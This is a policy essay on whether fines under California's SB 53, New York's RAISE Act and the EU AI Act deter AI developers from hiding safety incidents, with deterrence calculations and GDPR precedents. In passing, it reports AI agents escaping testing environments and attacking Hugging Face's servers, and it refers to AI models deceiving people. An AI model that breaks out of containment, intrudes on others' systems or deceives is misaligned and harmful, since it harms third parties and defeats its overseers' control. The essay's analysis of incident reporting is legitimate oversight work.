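For a company just above SB 53's $500 million threshold, by contrast, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about seventeen and a half hours' worth.

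### Comparing the fine with the cost of exposure

Expressing a fine as minutes of a company's revenue doesn't show whether it deters. If reporting an incident would cost $50,000 and half of all hidden incidents are discovered and fined, a $1 million fine is more than enough to deter hiding one, even for a company worth a trillion dollars.

San Francisco Public Press makes another comparison that can mislead. It divides the $1 million by the 50 casualties in its account of a mass-casualty event and gets $20,000 per life. This treats the fine as a penalty for the deaths, but the fine is for breaking a reporting or disclosure rule. The victims' families could still sue over the deaths.

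The reporting condition from the previous section is a better test. With no concealment loss (L = 0), a company reports if K ≤ q(K + F). The fine therefore deters concealment only if the probability of being caught, q, is at least K/(K + F).

Suppose, for illustration, that exposure of an incident would cost Anthropic 1% of one week's revenue, or about $15.6 million. A $1 million fine then deters silence only if q is above about 94%, and a $3 million fine only if q is above about 84%. If exposure would cost only $100,000, the $1 million fine deters silence when q is above about 9%. The table gives the lowest q at which various fines deter silence, including the $10 million and $30 million fines that New York's legislature originally chose.

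| Cost of exposure (K), illustrative | $1 million fine | $3 million fine | $10 million fine | $30 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 9% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| $1 million | 50% | 25% | 9% | 3% |
| $15.6 million | 94% | 84% | 61% | 34% |
| $156 million | 99% | 98% | 94% | 84% |

The critics' point about revenue is stronger if the cost of exposure grows with the business, because a fixed cap then deters less as the company grows. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, 1% of a week's revenue is about $96,000, and California's fine deters if q is at least about 9%. For Anthropic, the same proportional loss raises that threshold to 94%. A rapidly growing developer could go from the lower threshold to the higher one in a few years without any change in the law.

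The table also shows that restoring the old $10 million cap would change the decision to report for only a limited range of incidents. When q is 50%, the smallest fine that deters equals K, so raising the cap from $1 million to $10 million changes the decision only for incidents that would cost between $1 million and $10 million to reveal. When q is 10%, it changes the decision only for those that would cost between about $111,000 and $1.1 million. At that q, an incident with a K of $15.6 million would need a fine of about $140 million.

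Nobody has measured K for a real AI incident. OpenAI has said that tightening security for training and testing its models caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), which suggests the sums can be large. But a company alarmed by its own models might well make such changes even if it told no one about the incident, and costs it would bear either way don't affect its choice of whether to report.

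A more serious problem is that the illustration treats a report as no cheaper than public exposure, when California keeps these reports out of its public records. Suppose a confidential report costs $100,000 in lawyers' time and official questions, while public exposure would cost $15.6 million. Silence then costs q times $16.6 million on average, so reporting is cheaper whenever q is above about 0.6%. Nearly all of the deterrence comes from the threat of exposure, not the $1 million fine.

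This works only if the developer trusts officials to keep the report confidential. They may share it with other parts of government, and it could prompt an investigation. Mission Local reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation after the Hugging Face hack became public. The critics are right about a developer that expects a confidential report to have the same consequences as a public scandal, because it faces something close to the original $15.6 million.

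### How the caps shrank

California legislators had earlier proposed much larger penalties in SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed. A developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train its model for a first offence, and up to 30% for repeat offences, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so these ceilings would have started at about $10 million and $30 million. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, they would have been $100 million and $300 million.

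These penalties were mainly for harm. The committee says they applied when a model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Such penalties increase K, which makes hiding an incident more attractive. SB 1047 would have been a much harsher law, but its headline percentages are a poor guide to how well it would have deterred failures to report.

In the part of his veto message that the committee quotes, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not object there to the size of the penalties, and he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

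SB 53 originally set tiered fines, with larger fines for more serious violations, up to $10 million. Amendments printed a week before the Assembly's final vote in September 2025 replaced the tiers with a single cap of $1 million. Some secondary accounts still attribute the $10 million tier to the law, possibly because they relied on the earlier draft.

The committee lists the cut among several changes intended to "address opposition concerns". Nobody has given a fuller public explanation. Erik Mebust, a spokesman for the bill's author, Scott Wiener, told San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the Public Press asked who made particular changes and why, Wiener's office said it was unable to answer.

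*SB 53*, an article by Jon Iwry of Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, considers two explanations. California may have preferred to prevent catastrophes rather than punish companies after them, or the bill's sponsors may have made concessions to the industry so that the bill would survive where SB 1047 had not. The second explains the timing better, since a bill can be preventive with a $10 million cap as easily as with a $1 million one.

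The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, thought even $1 million was too much, complaining that the bill imposed the fine for "a possible paperwork error". They have a point, because the same cap covers a badly drafted document and a concealed disaster. But the fine depends on severity, so the state need not charge $1 million for a clerical error. Tiered caps would have answered the complaint better than one low cap for every violation.

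The groups also asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, which the Legislature did not grant. Such a period might be harmless for most paperwork, but it would have eliminated deterrence for incident reports, because a company could say nothing, wait to see whether anyone found out, and then file the missing report without paying a fine. The company would lose qK on average by staying silent, which is always less than the K it would lose by reporting on time.

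The amendments that cut California's fine also made hidden incidents harder to find. They dropped independent audits, which were due to start in 2030, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described enforcement without the audits as more "trust" than "verify", since catching a violation would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up.

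New York's legislature at first kept its larger fines, passing the RAISE Act in 2025 with maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. CCIA called these "significantly heavier penalties" than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, only after the legislature agreed to amend it. According to *The new frontier*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lawmakers introduced the amendment in January 2026 and Hochul signed it in March, bringing New York "neatly into alignment with California".

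Aligning state laws gives companies one set of rules to follow. That is a reasonable argument for matching definitions and deadlines, but a weaker one for matching fines, because a company can comply with two laws that carry different penalties as easily as with two that carry the same one. New York did keep a higher ceiling of $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Illinois then adopted New York's figures in an act that its House passed unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In effect, both states started from a concession that helped one bill pass the California Legislature.

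### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

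Neither Constantin nor Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions any request to change the penalties. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could create a "moat" around OpenAI, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the monitoring. A higher fine for failing to report would not give OpenAI that advantage.

California does not appear to have acted on the request. The legislative session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI published the request. The law firm WilmerHale's review of the session, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), highlights two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, that set up a system of independent AI audits, but its main points do not include an amendment to SB 53.

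If the Legislature later takes up the proposal to require reports of intrusions that hurt nobody, the size of the cap will matter more than it does now. Unlike most of the present triggers, that duty would cover many events that a developer could realistically hide, and the penalty would still be capped at $1 million.

### How violations might add up

Defenders of the caps can answer that $1 million is the maximum for *one* violation, and that a company hiding an incident is likely to commit several. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the penalty covers missed reports, false statements, breaches of the developer's own framework, and failure to publish or send a compliant document. No court has yet decided how to count violations.

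A missed report, counted alone, is a single violation with a penalty of at most $1 million. A more ambitious attorney general could also count misleading statements in the company's later filings. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, and must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A company that hid an incident for a year might send four misleading summaries and publish, say, three misleading transparency reports. With the missed report and a breach of its framework, that makes nine violations and a maximum penalty of $9 million. In the $15.6 million illustration, the chance of being caught needed to deter the company would then fall from 94% to 63%.

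The nine violations would not be independent, though. SB 53 excludes good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. If the company had a plausible legal opinion that the event was not a critical safety incident, it could use that opinion against almost every count.

The same nine violations could cost $25 million in New York or Illinois, at $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other eight. A court might instead apply the higher figure only to companies the state had already penalised, making the total $9 million. If all three states counted nine violations and won on every point, the fines could reach $59 million, which would be enough to deter in the illustration if q is above about 21%. That total is close to the most the acts could plausibly yield for one hidden incident, and reaching it would require three attorneys general to succeed with an untested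 theory.

A state could also try to count each AI agent separately. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, so a penalty of $1 million for each would total $700 million. But the duty is to report a critical safety incident, and a coordinated attack by 700 agents looks much more like one incident than 700. The definition of catastrophic risk also refers to harm from a "single incident".

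### Court orders

A court order that restricts what a company may do can cost it far more than a fine. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek injunctions and punitive damages as well as penalties. The committee's account of SB 53's enforcement mentions only the civil penalty. The Attorney General might still try to use California's general unfair competition law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices.

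An order to file the missing report would add almost nothing to deterrence, because by the time a court issued it, the state would already know about the incident and the company would only be doing what it should have done at the start. By contrast, an order for several years of outside monitoring that cost the company $20 million would have the same effect in the reporting condition as adding $20 million to F. But such an order would deter developers only if they expected it, and the state acts give them little reason to.

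### Laws meant to gather information

Supporters of SB 53 often reply that it was meant to generate evidence, not to work by punishment. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the act as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for use in later policy. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, called its transparency requirements "evidence-generating policy" in an interview with San Francisco Public Press. On this view, a modest fine is enough to establish the duty to report, and legislators can add stronger rules once they know more.

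A small fine may have some of that effect. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on catastrophic risks, told the same paper that even a low fine sends a message to technology companies, because without any financial penalty they would have "absolutely no reason to comply".

But the goal of gathering information doesn't justify a weak penalty, because the law fails if companies withhold that information. Ziosi and co-authors themselves want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It is hard to tell whether that is happening. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. A lack of reports could mean that no incident has met the threshold, or that a developer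 has concealed one.

Partial compliance would also distort the evidence. If fines are too small to affect the decision to report, companies will tend to report incidents that would do them little harm or are likely to come out anyway, and withhold those that would do them more harm and are easy to hide. A legislature that relied on California's annual summaries of the reports could conclude that serious deception by AI models is rare when companies had withheld reports of it to protect themselves.

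## Fines set as a share of revenue

The EU lets the maximum fine rise with a company's revenue, which avoids the main weakness of a fixed cap. A developer of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat to a particular developer depends on which revenue counts, which year is used, and how much of the maximum the European Commission would impose in practice.

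### How the EU works out the fine

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, applies the 3% to the provider's total worldwide turnover "in the preceding financial year", so sales outside Europe count. The Commission must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently before it can impose a fine. It bases the amount on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and considers proportionality and any commitments the provider has made, including those under the code of practice. The provider can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The article sets no starting figure for a late or missing report.

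It also doesn't specify which event the "preceding" year comes before. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, uses almost the same phrase. In 2022 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, drafted guidelines on GDPR fines. According to Data Protection Report's *EDPB publishes guidance on calculating GDPR fines* (2022), the guidelines use the year before the fining decision, not the year before the infringement. The Commission may read the AI Act the same way, but those guidelines don't bind it.

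It is also unsettled whether the turnover of the whole corporate group counts, as it does under the GDPR. Pingen (2025), in *ECJ*, summarises the leading GDPR case, which concerned ILVA, a Danish furniture retailer owned by the Lars Larsen Group. According to Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups*, a prosecutor sought a fine of 1.5 million kroner based on the group's turnover, but the lower court imposed 100,000 kroner based on ILVA's own. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the group's turnover determines the maximum fine. McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the “undertaking”* notes that the actual fine must also reflect what the recipient can afford.

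That ruling relied on the word "undertaking", which in EU competition law means the whole economic unit. Article 99 of the AI Act, which covers most of the Act's other fines, uses the same word in the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, but Article 101 refers only to "providers". A subsidiary's lawyers could argue that the legislature chose the narrower word on purpose. The Commission could reply that a fine on a subsidiary with few sales of its own would not be "dissuasive", as Article 101 requires. Which reading prevails matters less to OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little besides AI, than to Google, whose parent company earns most of its money from advertising.

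### A ceiling that lags behind growth

Anthropic's revenue shows how much the choice of year can matter. *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026) gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. US rules require audited annual accounts in a share prospectus, so the 2025 figure is very probably audited. Anthropic then took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and nearly $17 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026). If the fourth quarter merely matches the October run rate of $81 billion a year, the total for 2026 will be about $54 billion.

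| Financial year | Anthropic's revenue | Maximum EU fine based on that year | Maximum as a share of that year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $17 million (the €15 million minimum ceiling) | 41% |
| 2024 | $386 million | $17 million (the €15 million minimum ceiling) | 4.4% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $138 million | 3% |
| 2026 (estimate) | $54 billion | $1.6 billion | 3% |

Suppose Anthropic failed to report an incident in the summer of 2026 and the Commission fined it in 2027. If "preceding" means before the decision, the maximum fine is about $1.6 billion. If it means before the infringement, the maximum is $138 million, or 0.17% of Anthropic's current run rate. California's $1 million penalty is roughly the same share of revenue for a company just above SB 53's $500 million threshold.

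Under the first reading, hiding an incident for a long time is riskier for a company that keeps growing, because the maximum fine will be higher by the time anyone finds out. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for these fines, gives the Commission five years to act from the day of the conduct. If the conduct continues, the five years begin only when it stops. A company that still hasn't reported an incident is arguably still breaking the rule, so it may not be able to wait out the five years.

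### Why a percentage might deter better

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes fining developers a percentage of annual turnover if they fail to register their most capable models with the government. Like incident reporting, a registry relies on companies to hand over information that officials do not have.

The best argument for a percentage fine is that it can deter large and small developers equally. A large developer probably has more to lose from exposure than a small one. If exposure costs a fraction k of yearly revenue and the fine is a fraction f, revenue cancels out of the reporting condition, and the fine deters silence whenever the odds of being caught, q, are at least k/(k + f). With the previous section's exposure cost of 1% of one week's revenue, or about 0.02% of a year's, and a fine of 3%, a company of any size would report if q were above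 about 0.6%. For California's $1 million fine to deter silence, q must be about 9% for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 94% for Anthropic.

Growth weakens this result if the fine is based on an earlier year's revenue. If revenue has since grown by a factor of g, the fine is only f/g of current revenue. Anthropic's run rate is nearly eighteen times its 2025 revenue, so a fine of 3% of 2025 revenue would need a q of about 10%, which is still far below 94%.

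With a percentage, legislators also don't have to forecast the industry's revenue. A fixed maximum set in 2023 to match 3% of Anthropic's revenue would have been $1.2 million. Three years later, the legislature would have had to multiply it by about 1,300 to keep it at 3%.

### Where a percentage goes wrong

The reporting condition includes the cost of exposure, not revenue, and revenue can be a poor proxy for that cost. A conglomerate with €300 billion in turnover might earn €1 billion of it from AI. The group's maximum fine would be €9 billion, or nine years of AI revenue. If exposing a minor incident would cost 1% of a week's AI revenue, about €190,000, a fine of €1.7 million would be enough to make the company report, even with a 10% chance of being caught.

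The Commission would never charge €9 billion for a report two days late, because the fine must be proportionate. Defenders of percentages can fairly say that a ceiling is meant for the worst case. Using turnover to calculate the actual fine is a more serious problem. Germany's privacy regulators published a model in 2019 that did this, and a German court fiercely criticised it in 2020 for relying so heavily on worldwide turnover, according to Orrick's *EDPB Releases New Guidelines on the Calculation of Administrative Fines* (2022).

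The maximum fine can be small relative to the value of a developer with hardly any sales. A company worth €20 billion with a turnover of €50 million would face a maximum of €15 million, less than a thousandth of its value. Without the fixed €15 million alternative, the maximum would be only €1.5 million. Such a company might have a great deal to hide, since its value depends on what investors expect of its next model.

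The €15 million alternative is harsher on small companies than on large ones. For a provider with €100 million in annual turnover, it amounts to 15% of that turnover. Article 99 protects small firms by applying the lower of its two limits, but Article 101 has no such exception.

Fines set at the same share of revenue also burden companies unequally. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's adjusted profit was about 10% of revenue in the first half of 2026, so a fine of 3% of revenue would have taken nearly a third of that profit. The same fine would take less than a tenth of the profit of a mature software company with a 40% margin. Revenue is still harder for a company to reduce than profit, and a fine based on profit would have been zero for Anthropic, which made an operating loss on its ordinary accounts, before those adjustments.

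### Other ways to set the maximum

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing used to train a model, which allows a large penalty even when a developer has little revenue. For a developer with $500 million in training costs and $50 million in revenue, a penalty of 10% of training costs would be $50 million, about three times the EU maximum. But training costs have no fixed relation to the cost of exposure either. A model that cost little to train can still cause a costly scandal, and falling computing prices would lower the penalty for a model of the same ability. Developers and regulators would also argue over which failed experiments and shared data centres to include.

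Unlike the other options, a fine for each day a report is overdue grows when detection is poor. Suppose the fine is $100,000 a day. If an incident has a 1% chance of coming to light each day, it will stay hidden for 100 days on average, and the average fine will be $10 million. If the daily chance is 0.1%, the averages rise to 1,000 days and $100 million. The state doesn't need to estimate the odds of detection in advance, but if an incident never comes to light, the company still pays no fine.

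A daily fine would also give a company that has already missed the deadline a reason to report sooner. But a company that has waited a long time may owe so much that it prefers to stay silent. After 300 days, the company in the example would owe $30 million if it came forward. The state could solve this by forgiving most of the accumulated fine for companies that report an incident before anyone else discovers it.

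Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", the EU's usual term for a recurring charge, and the procedural regulation sets time limits for imposing one. Neither text gives a daily rate or specifies the conditions under which the Commission may impose the payment.

A fine set as a multiple of what the company hoped to gain by staying silent is the option closest to the theory. US federal criminal law already lets courts fine an offender up to twice the gain from a crime or the loss it caused. If F is twice K and there is no concealment loss, a company reports only when q is at least one third. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the fine would have to be nine times K. A regulator would also need to prove the gain, which might be easier after exposure because the company's lost customers and internal emails would both be evidence.

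Some penalties don't involve money. McKernon and colleagues want a rule that businesses may use only registered models, with the threat of fines second. A developer that failed to register would then lose customers straight away. This approach is harder to apply to incident reporting, since officials cannot bar a model over a report they don't know is missing.

### What privacy regulators have charged for late reports

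No one has yet paid a fine under Article 101, so the GDPR is the nearest guide to how Europe uses a ceiling based on turnover. The GDPR requires organisations to tell a regulator about most personal data breaches within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a late or missing notice is 2% of turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher, rather than the better-known 4% that applies to other violations.

In the best-known cases, fines have been far below even that limit. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 in 2020 for reporting a breach late and documenting it poorly. The Dutch regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. In 2024 the Irish regulator fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach of Facebook accounts, but only €11 million of that was for an incomplete notification and poor records. The maximums below are estimates, calculated as 2% of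 group turnover in the year before each decision.

| Company | Decision | Fine for notification and record-keeping | Approximate maximum | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2020 | €450,000 | €57 million | 0.8% |
| Booking.com | 2020 | €475,000 | €250 million | 0.2% |
| Meta | 2024 | €11 million | €2.6 billion | 0.4% |

Smaller organisations have also paid small fines. A fines database lists a penalty of €11,996, about 0.1% of the €10 million limit, in August 2026 for a housing cooperative that told neither the regulator nor the people affected about a breach (Holzhofer (2026), in *11.996 Euro Bußgeld gegen Wohnungsbaugenossenschaft*). It also lists a €1,721 fine in November for a Polish public agency over a missing notice (Holzhofer (2026), in *1.721 Euro Bußgeld gegen Agencja Restrukturyzacji i Modernizacji Rolnictwa (ARiMR)*).

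Under the 2022 draft guidelines, which came after the Twitter and Booking.com decisions, a regulator starts from a percentage of the legal maximum, no more than 10% for an infringement of low seriousness, and then adjusts the sum to the facts of the case. A higher maximum should therefore raise ordinary fines too, though they can still be a small fraction of it.

Twitter and Booking.com were fined for reporting their own breaches late, so a company that deliberately concealed one could expect a larger fine. The Commission may also be tougher than the privacy regulators. It enforces EU competition law, under which it fined Google €4.3 billion in 2018.

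The other €240 million in fines against Meta punished Facebook's failure to build in proper data protection. That penalizes the underlying problem, so it belongs in K. If those fines were all a company stood to lose, it would report such a breach only if its chance of being caught were above about 96%. A regulator can lower that threshold by adding to the main fine when a company has hidden the breach. The European Data Protection Board's *Italian DPA fines Wind Tre EUR 1,7 million for data security failures* describes another penalty, from May 2026, for poor security rather than a late notice.

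Twitter also waited nearly two years for a decision after its breach notice, and Meta waited more than six. Ireland's regulator cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it, and an appeal can delay confirmation for years. For a company that discounts future costs at 10% a year, a fine due in six years is equivalent to paying 56% of it today.

For Anthropic, the share of the maximum fine that the Commission charges would matter more than the maximum itself. The table uses the estimated maximum of $1.6 billion and the earlier illustration in which exposure and reporting each cost $15.6 million and there is no concealment loss.

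| Share of the maximum charged | Fine | Lowest q at which the fine deters silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.6 billion | 1% |
| 10% | $160 million | 9% |
| 1% | $16 million | 49% |
| 0.2% | $3.2 million | 83% |

If the Commission set fines at 0.2% to 0.8% of the maximum, as regulators did in the three GDPR cases, Anthropic would pay roughly $3 million to $13 million. The lower figure is close to the $3 million New York and Illinois will be able to impose for a later violation. Three cases are too few to predict what the Commission will do, but a developer's lawyers would probably start from cases like these when estimating the risk.

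### Where EU enforcement stands

The Commission has had the power to fine for only four months. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement doesn't begin until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The regulation on procedure took effect on 10 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

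The AI Office has so far requested information from companies. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that it had sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, Constantin reported. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

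*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations of the two companies could follow in December 2026 or January 2027. The investigations would cover the summer's intrusions by AI agents into Hugging Face and three other organisations. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents affected any organisations based in the EU.

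The Commission would not fine a company soon after opening a case. It must first send the company its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply in writing, and let the company's outside lawyers see the evidence. The procedural regulation sets no deadline for a final decision.

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the European market, if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. For a developer with large European sales, that could cost far more than a typical fine. But the threat may not encourage reporting. If a company thinks its own report might lead to such an order, the threat raises K and gives the company more reason to stay silent.

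Both companies may be able to rely on the Act's research exemption, because the intrusions happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers questioned that reading in October. If the lawyers are right, the maximum fine for a similar incident with an unreleased model is zero, whatever percentage of revenue the Act sets. A 50% chance that the exemption applies would halve the expected fine. In the table, a $16 million fine would then deter only as much as an $8 million fine, and the q needed would rise from 49% to 66%.

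The theory Bloomberg described concerns how the companies assessed risks, so developers would not learn from a fine on that basis what they would pay for failing to report an incident. The unreported RubyGems episode would be a better test, but the Commission has announced no proceedings over it.

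## The case that reputation and lawsuits deter more than fines

The calculations for California and the EU left out the concealment loss, L, which is everything a company loses, beyond the fine, because it hid an incident. If customers, investors and juries would punish concealment heavily, the caps and percentages that legislators debate determine only the smallest part of the penalty.

The figures make this view plausible. If exposure would cost Anthropic $15.6 million and the odds of being caught are 10%, it would take a further penalty of about $140 million to deter the company from staying silent. That is far more than California can fine it for one missed report, but only about 0.01% of its $1.3 trillion market value, so a fall in its share price too small to notice would be enough.

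### What a company loses when its silence comes out

A bank that runs an AI agent inside its systems can't inspect the underlying model, so it relies on the developer to tell it when the agent has misbehaved elsewhere. If the bank learns that the developer hid one incident, it has to wonder whether there were others. It might move to a rival, or demand audits and a lower price. The developer's employees may also leave, particularly researchers who joined because of its safety promises and could easily find work elsewhere.

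Losing customers and staff reduces the profits that investors expect, so the company's share price falls or, if it is private, its next investors pay less for their stake. Most of that drop in value is investors' estimate of the other losses, so adding the drop to those losses would count the same money twice.

Shareholders can also sue if misleading statements inflated the price they paid. Silence alone is usually not enough, because investors have to point to a statement that the silence made misleading. SB 53 makes such statements easier to find by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. The threat is greater for a listed company, because its shareholders can bring a class action and rely on the market price to show that a false statement affected them. Anthropic has faced that threat since it listed in November.

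US law is especially strict about the prospectus for a share sale. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them, but they can recover only losses below the offer price. Suppose Anthropic had left a serious incident out of its prospectus, and its shares later fell on the news from their first-day close of $97 to $90. Buyers in the offering would still have a gain over the $83 offer price and would recover nothing under this rule. If the shares fell to $75, claims could reach about $7.8 billion.

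Merken and Scarcella explain that the Federal Trade Commission could also use consumer protection law to pursue a developer that hid known security weaknesses or made inaccurate claims about its safeguards. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so it would normally issue an order first and seek fines only if the company broke it. If an AI system appeared to commit a crime, the Justice Department could use fraud, securities and computer crime laws against the developer, arguing that it had knowingly or recklessly allowed the crime. A hidden record of earlier incidents would help prosecutors show that the developer knew.

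The same record could be very damaging in an injury suit. In California, a defendant who intentionally concealed an important fact can face punitive damages. The developer's position is worse if the model later hurts someone else in the same way, because the second victim can argue that the developer knew of the danger and warned nobody.

Finally, a developer could lose government contracts. US procurement rules let officials bar a contractor whose conduct shows a lack of business integrity, though an agency that depends on one of the few frontier models might be slow to use that power.

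### Evidence from fraud, pollution and finance

Economists estimate reputational losses from share prices. They measure how far a company's shares fall when news of its misconduct breaks, subtract the fines, settlements and other losses they can account for, and attribute the rest to reputation.

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) applied this method to US companies that had misrepresented their finances, using all 585 federal enforcement actions for such misrepresentation from 1978 to 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value as the news came out. Fines and class-action settlements explained only about 9% of that loss. Another 25% of it was the shares falling to where honest accounts would have put them, and the remaining two-thirds was lost reputation.

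Legal penalties were typically small. Regulators fined only 47 of the 585 companies, and the median fine was $890,000, which is close to California's cap for a missed AI report. Shareholders' 231 lawsuits led to a few very large settlements, but the median payment was $800,000.

For every dollar by which false accounts had inflated a company's value, the company lost that dollar when caught, plus 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation. In the reporting condition, the first dollar is K, because the company would also have lost it by reporting honestly. On these figures, a company does better financially by being honest if its chance of being caught is above about 25%. If the government abolished every legal penalty, that threshold would rise only to about 27%.

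The study by Karpoff and colleagues is the best evidence that fines are a minor deterrent, but it has weaknesses. It counts the cost of investigations and new controls as lost reputation, though a company that came forward voluntarily would probably bear some of those costs too. It also covers only companies that got caught. Because nobody knows how many did not, Karpoff and colleagues decline to make strong claims about how large legal penalties should be.

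Studies of pollution give a very different result. In 2005 Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly examined 478 environmental violations from 1980 to 2000. According to Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by an asset manager's research centre, shares fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation. Expected fines, damages and clean-up costs explained most of the loss. Reputation accounted for about a fifth in the main comparison, a share not statistically distinguishable from zero. Shares fell further in cases that ended in larger fines or damages. A later replication with newer cases again found no significant reputational loss.

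The usual explanation is that a polluter mostly harms people who don't do business with it. Investors who bought shares relying on false accounts will demand better terms next time, but people living beside a polluted river may have no dealings with the polluter that they could change in response.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) tested this explanation in the UK. British regulators at the time generally kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together, so the researchers could look for a share-price reaction on a single day. They began with 341 cases from 2001 to 2011 and kept 40, excluding cases that involved individuals or unlisted companies, had leaked beforehand, or coincided with something else that might have moved the shares.

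In the 26 cases where a firm had wronged its customers or investors, its shares fell by 2.62% over three days, relative to what the market would predict. In the other 14, where the victims were outsiders, the shares rose by 0.24%, a change that was not statistically significant. Across the whole sample, reputational losses were nearly nine times the financial penalties.

Armour and colleagues found no relationship between the size of the penalty and the reputational loss, which supports the idea that a regulator can do a lot of damage with a small fine. They also found that larger firms lost proportionately less, which is a reason not to apply these percentages to a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

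### Whether AI incidents are more like fraud or pollution

Many of the incidents that worry legislators, such as cyberattacks and biological weapon attacks, would harm people who may never have been the developer's customers. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, did not obviously harm OpenAI's customers. By this reasoning, AI incidents resemble pollution, and reputation would do little to deter developers from hiding them.

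The closest match in the British data, failure to report transactions, is also discouraging. It accounted for seven of the 14 cases with outside victims, and the duty exists mainly to help regulators watch the market. A developer that doesn't report an incident to California's disaster agency breaks a similar rule, and its customers may not care much. However, Armour and colleagues counted late announcements to the stock market as wrongs against investors. A listed developer that hid an expensive incident from its shareholders would fit better in that group, where the losses were large.

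AI customers would probably react more strongly than a polluter's customers. An oil spill doesn't make the petrol worse, but an agent that breaks out of a test and attacks a stranger's servers may be much the same agent that a customer runs on its own servers. Karpoff and colleagues found larger reputational losses at companies that relied more on implicit contracts (unwritten expectations about how a firm will behave). AI developers probably rely on these heavily, since their customers can't check most of what they say about safety.

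Public reaction could also favour the company, because a skilful attack by its model is evidence that the model is capable. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes a divided public reaction to OpenAI's announcement. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told the outlet that calling the model "rogue" shifted the blame from the company to its product.

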